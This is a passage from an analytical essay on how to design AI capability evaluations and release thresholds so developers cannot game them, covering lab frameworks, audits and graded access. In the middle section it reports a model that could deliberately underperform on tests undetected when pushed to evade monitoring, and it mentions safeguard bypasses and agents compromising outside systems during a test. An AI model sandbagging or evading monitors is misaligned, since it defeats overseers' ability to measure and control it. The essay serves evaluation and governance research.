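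FrontierMath had private content too, but one developer owned it. A hybrid test therefore needs a public list of who paid for the questions, who can see them and who has the answers. Truong and colleagues ask for openness about who defines a benchmark and how, and warn about conflicts of interest. Their evidence that the hybrid approach builds trust is limited, because they rate four AI benchmarks on privacy, openness and trust by their own judgment and don't measure whether developers game hybrid tests less or trust them more.

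## Can AI release decisions use these defenses?

In the cases discussed so far, the evaluator could set a cutoff and the developer had to accept it. In late 2026, the company that built a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) usually decides for itself whether to release it, and the threshold the model has to meet is often described in words rather than set as a number.

### How current rules draw their lines

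OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research (self-improvement). A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. The framework defines nearly all the levels in words. For example, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in making a known threat. One definition of Critical self-improvement comes closest to a numerical threshold. A model meets it by letting OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

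OpenAI also sets numeric "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests. These are scores, fixed in advance, that suggest a model may have reached a level. A group of senior staff weighs the scores against other evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. The framework doesn't publish the indicative scores, so the developer knows the cutoff but the public doesn't. This is the reverse of a hidden threshold, and it does nothing to discourage gaming.

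Anthropic has also relied on judgment in applying its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2025, it gave Claude Opus 4 its stricter ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, although it had not established that the model had done so. A rule that requires protections whenever the developer can't rule out a crossing works much like a published threshold with a safety margin.

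The EU AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10^25 operations, so a developer can calculate beforehand whether a training run will exceed it. A developer above the threshold can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it, so trimming a training run to stay under 10^25 gains a developer less than it would if only compute counted. Exceeding the threshold adds duties, such as assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents, but doesn't block a release.

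MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark awards one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Most of the boundaries are relative to a reference system. A system is Good if it gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as the reference, and Very Good if it gives fewer than half as many. Developers know these boundaries and can practice on public prompts, but MLCommons grades their systems on hidden prompts.

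AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States test models under voluntary agreements and do not set a pass mark. They report what they find, and the developer decides how to respond.

| Rule | Kind of line | What the developer knows beforehand | Who decides | Do consequences come in degrees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Judgment, informed by preset scores | Everything, since it sets the lines | OpenAI's leadership | Two levels, then case by case |
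| Anthropic's policy, as applied in 2025 | Judgment | Everything, for the same reason | Anthropic | Successive levels of protection |
| EU compute threshold | Number, with exceptions by judgment | The number | European Commission | One step up in duties |
| AILuminate | Numbers | The boundaries, but not the test prompts | MLCommons grades; others act on the grade | Five grades |
| AISI and CAISI tests | None | Varies by test | The developer | No consequence attached |

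These rules contain published lines, hidden questions and several kinds of grading, but none of them draws a cutoff at random.

The US government has also restricted releases without stating a threshold. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Informal negotiation ended both restrictions within weeks. Without a stated threshold, a developer has no cutoff to game, but it can lobby officials and has no score to aim for.

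### When the developer wants a low score

A developer benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, and it can get one by testing badly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes AISI cyberattack tests in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget.

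The tools around the model matter just as much. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaws in its first published test. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. They conclude that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities, but not an upper bound.

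All three defenses are weaker if a developer can lower the score by spending less on the test. Gaming then saves money, so no band is wide enough to deter it. Hiding the questions doesn't help much either, because a developer doesn't need to see them to give the model poor tools.

The remedy is to specify how hard the evaluator must try. OpenAI's framework calls for testing with the best available tools and with a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its coding tool. But a model can also hold back on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. In such cases, the framework allows OpenAI to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability instead of using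 the measured score.

### GPT-6 Astra and access by degrees

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical in cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. It confirmed the rating on September 1 and began a broad release two days later.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had the model attack a well-protected browser, where it found new flaws and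 took control of the computer. Refreshing the test was similar to the recommended practice of rotating questions, but OpenAI made its final decision by judging all the evidence.

OpenAI then gave users tiered access to the model's capabilities. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes the last tier, which OpenAI added in November.

| Users | Access |
|---|---|
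| Users flagged as high risk | Astra, with refusals covering a wider range of requests |
| General users | Astra, with refusals and automatic monitoring |
| A small group of testers, then the Daybreak Blue program | Astra for advanced cybersecurity work |
| Selected customers of the Daybreak Red program, then all approved ones | GPT-6 Cyber, a separate model for authorized attacks that test a system's defenses |

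Access under this arrangement varies with the customer rather than the score, so it isn't a graded schedule. The same was true when the US government licensed chip exports to China. OpenAI's published rules don't specify how much wider the release would have been if Astra had been slightly less capable. The arrangement therefore reduces the damage from a release but leaves a sharp incentive to score just below the threshold.

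In practice, the Critical threshold was a less abrupt cutoff than the framework suggests. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller work continued. Some of the new monitoring applied to every model at least as capable as Sol, and OpenAI extended it to all of Astra's tool use because of Astra's possible Critical rating. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, which is a moderate burden rather than a ban.

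OpenAI declared the Critical rating itself, although it meant delay and expense. That counts against the view that a developer will always find a way to stay below its own threshold. However, security customers can also see from a Critical rating that the product is powerful, so OpenAI may have had less reason to avoid it than a developer would with, say, a biological-weapons rating.

Graded access works only if the safeguards can separate dangerous users from the rest. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to get around the restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success and there were no other safeguards, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI adds classifiers and account monitoring for this reason. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*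 (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may also block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Stakes larger than the scale

With stakes of 300 and a gaming cost of 2, the random band is too wide for a 100-point test. A leading laboratory's stakes are probably even higher.

But the stakes are the difference between passing and failing, so an evaluator can lower them by making failure less costly. Suppose the 300 is a year's sales, and a model that fails is released a month later with extra safeguards. Failing then costs about 25, a month's sales, and the band only has to be 12.5 points wide. Astra's weeks of delay were roughly this kind of consequence.

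Lawmakers are already considering waiting periods for another purpose. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, sets out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic plans to try 14 days. The waits he proposes don't depend on a test score. If a failed test led to a 14-day delay in the example above, the stakes would be about 11.5 and the band just under 6 points.

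This works only for models that the evaluator is willing to see released eventually. If some models must never be released, the difference between "later" and "never" is worth most of the original 300, and developers will game the threshold between them.

### Too few releases for luck to even out

A lottery is easier to defend when it applies to many cases. If 400 slightly unsafe products each have a 25% chance of approval, a regulator can expect about 100 approvals, give or take 17, and plan for them. With four frontier models at the same odds, the most likely result is one approval, but none or two are also common. The chance that at least one is approved is 68%, and one may be enough to cause a disaster.

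The small number also makes it hard to check whether the test works. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that models may become dangerous after only a few generations, so evaluators may never build a record of successful predictions. They propose requiring developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and have outside experts review them, with a regulator halting development if the developer can't justify those assumptions.

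An evaluator can also randomize over something more numerous than releases, by drawing hundreds of random questions for each model or auditing a random sample of a laboratory's records. Suppose a laboratory runs 200 safety tests a year and tampers with 20 of them. An auditor who inspects ten tests at random has about a two-in-three chance of picking at least one that was tampered with. If the auditor always recognizes tampering, a penalty of about 450 is enough to outweigh a gain of 300. If the laboratory tampers with only one test, the chance falls to 5% and the penalty has to be 6,000 to outweigh the same gain.

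Annual audits come too late to protect the public from a particular model. A company that releases four models a year will have replaced most of them by the time of the audit. Audits are better suited to checking the company's conduct, such as whether it trained on test questions or tested with reduced budgets.

### Evaluators who need the developer's permission

An evaluator can't keep a test secret or refuse a release if the developer decides what the evaluator may see. OpenAI has voluntarily given the independent evaluators METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning since GPT-5. AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards that worked on every harmful request it tried, but OpenAI had supplied those requests. The safeguards still failed, but a developer that supplies the requests could prepare for them.

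Both leading companies now support stronger outside evaluators. Amodei proposes mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, and evaluators with the same access as employees. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would place outside evaluators inside the laboratories. Bogen, who directs AI governance at the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that testers can't change a company's behavior without other tools. She also coauthored a paper warning that companies could capture their evaluators.

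An evaluator's honesty can depend heavily on who pays for the evaluation. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

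AI regulators could copy this arrangement. It is a much safer use of a lottery than a random cutoff, because chance decides who tests a model, not whether the model passes. The difficulty is finding enough qualified evaluators with no ties to the few companies they would test. The evaluators' methods may also be out of date. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

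### Harm that nobody can undo

OpenAI tracks a danger in its framework only if, among other conditions, the harm would be immediate or beyond repair. A random cutoff is hardest to justify for such harms because, even if it is right on average, a single wrong approval could let someone start an epidemic.

Harm can also occur before any release decision, and even a well-designed release threshold doesn't cover it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Barnett and Thiergart had warned in 2024 that training a powerful, misaligned model or using it internally could be catastrophic.

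Companies can respond by reviewing safety earlier and by separating the steps they can reverse from those they can't. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI now believes that frontier training should take place without live internet access. A company can withdraw hosted access to a model, so it can widen access gradually and learn from each step, and evaluators can tolerate some error at those steps. It can't recall published weights, so a fixed threshold with a generous margin is better for that decision than a randomized or graded one.

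### Developers who write their own rules

A company can't hide a cutoff from itself. It also can't credibly promise to follow a random draw that it runs in private, since nobody would know if it drew again.

Even a published threshold is weak if the company that set it can rewrite it. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. On August 18, 2026, eleven days after OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was still under way. OpenAI then rated Astra under the 2025 definition and judged its new safeguards sufficient. In effect, it decided what safeguards a Critical model needed while it had one waiting for release. A reasonable defense is that it is hard to specify safeguards for abilities that no model has yet shown. But an outsider can't tell whether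 a standard improved with experience or was changed to fit the product.

The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI has to announce the change, show that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions limit the damage, but two companies with such a clause could still gradually weaken their safeguards in response to each other.

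A company can use some of these defenses if it separates testing from training. Its safety team can write hidden questions and keep them from the people who train the model, as long as the same manager doesn't control both groups. A stronger defense is to have someone outside the company set the threshold. Amodei's proposal would allow a model to be blocked if its capabilities exceed certain limits without matching progress in safeguards, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for shared safety standards. A common standard would also make the clause about rivals less necessary.

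### Leaderboards, certificates and release gates

On a low-stakes leaderboard, an evaluator can use nearly all of these defenses. Mistakes do little harm and submissions are frequent, so the evaluator can draw hidden questions at random, replace them regularly, and report a new score only when it is clearly better than the last. It has no use for a random cutoff because a leaderboard doesn't need a cutoff. First place is still a notch, but the evaluator can soften it by letting models share a rank when the difference between their scores is within the noise. The evaluator should also publish a record of every attempt.

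A certification scheme needs published boundaries so that customers can understand its grades. Hidden questions and several grades can then provide most of the defense against gaming. Suppose a certificate is worth 10 in total, a cosmetic point costs 2, and four well-separated boundaries are worth 2.5 each. By the earlier formula for noisy scores, a standard error of 0.5 points is enough to deter gaming. Near a score of 80%, a test has that standard error with about 6,400 fresh questions per model, so the scheme can use a precise test and needs no separate lottery. It should assign auditors at random and retest certified products every year, or sooner if the developer changes the model. Where two boundaries are close together, or one grade is worth far more than the others, the certifier would have to ask fewer questions or accept some gaming.

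Fewer of these defenses can feasibly be combined for frontier release decisions. An independent evaluator tests a fixed copy of the model with strong tools, a large budget and questions the developer hasn't seen. It compares the result with a published threshold that includes a margin for abilities the test may have missed. A model that fails is not released, and no random draw can change that. A model that passes goes first to vetted customers through a service the developer can shut off, and access widens as evidence accumulates. A random cutoff is suitable only where failing means a short delay, but random audits can cover the developer's records throughout the year.

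Current institutions can already do the testing and the staged access, but they mostly lack the right to demand the model and the power to stop its release. If Congress gave evaluators access but no power to block a release, as Bogen fears, a hidden test would still produce better information than a public one, but the developer could release a model that had failed it.
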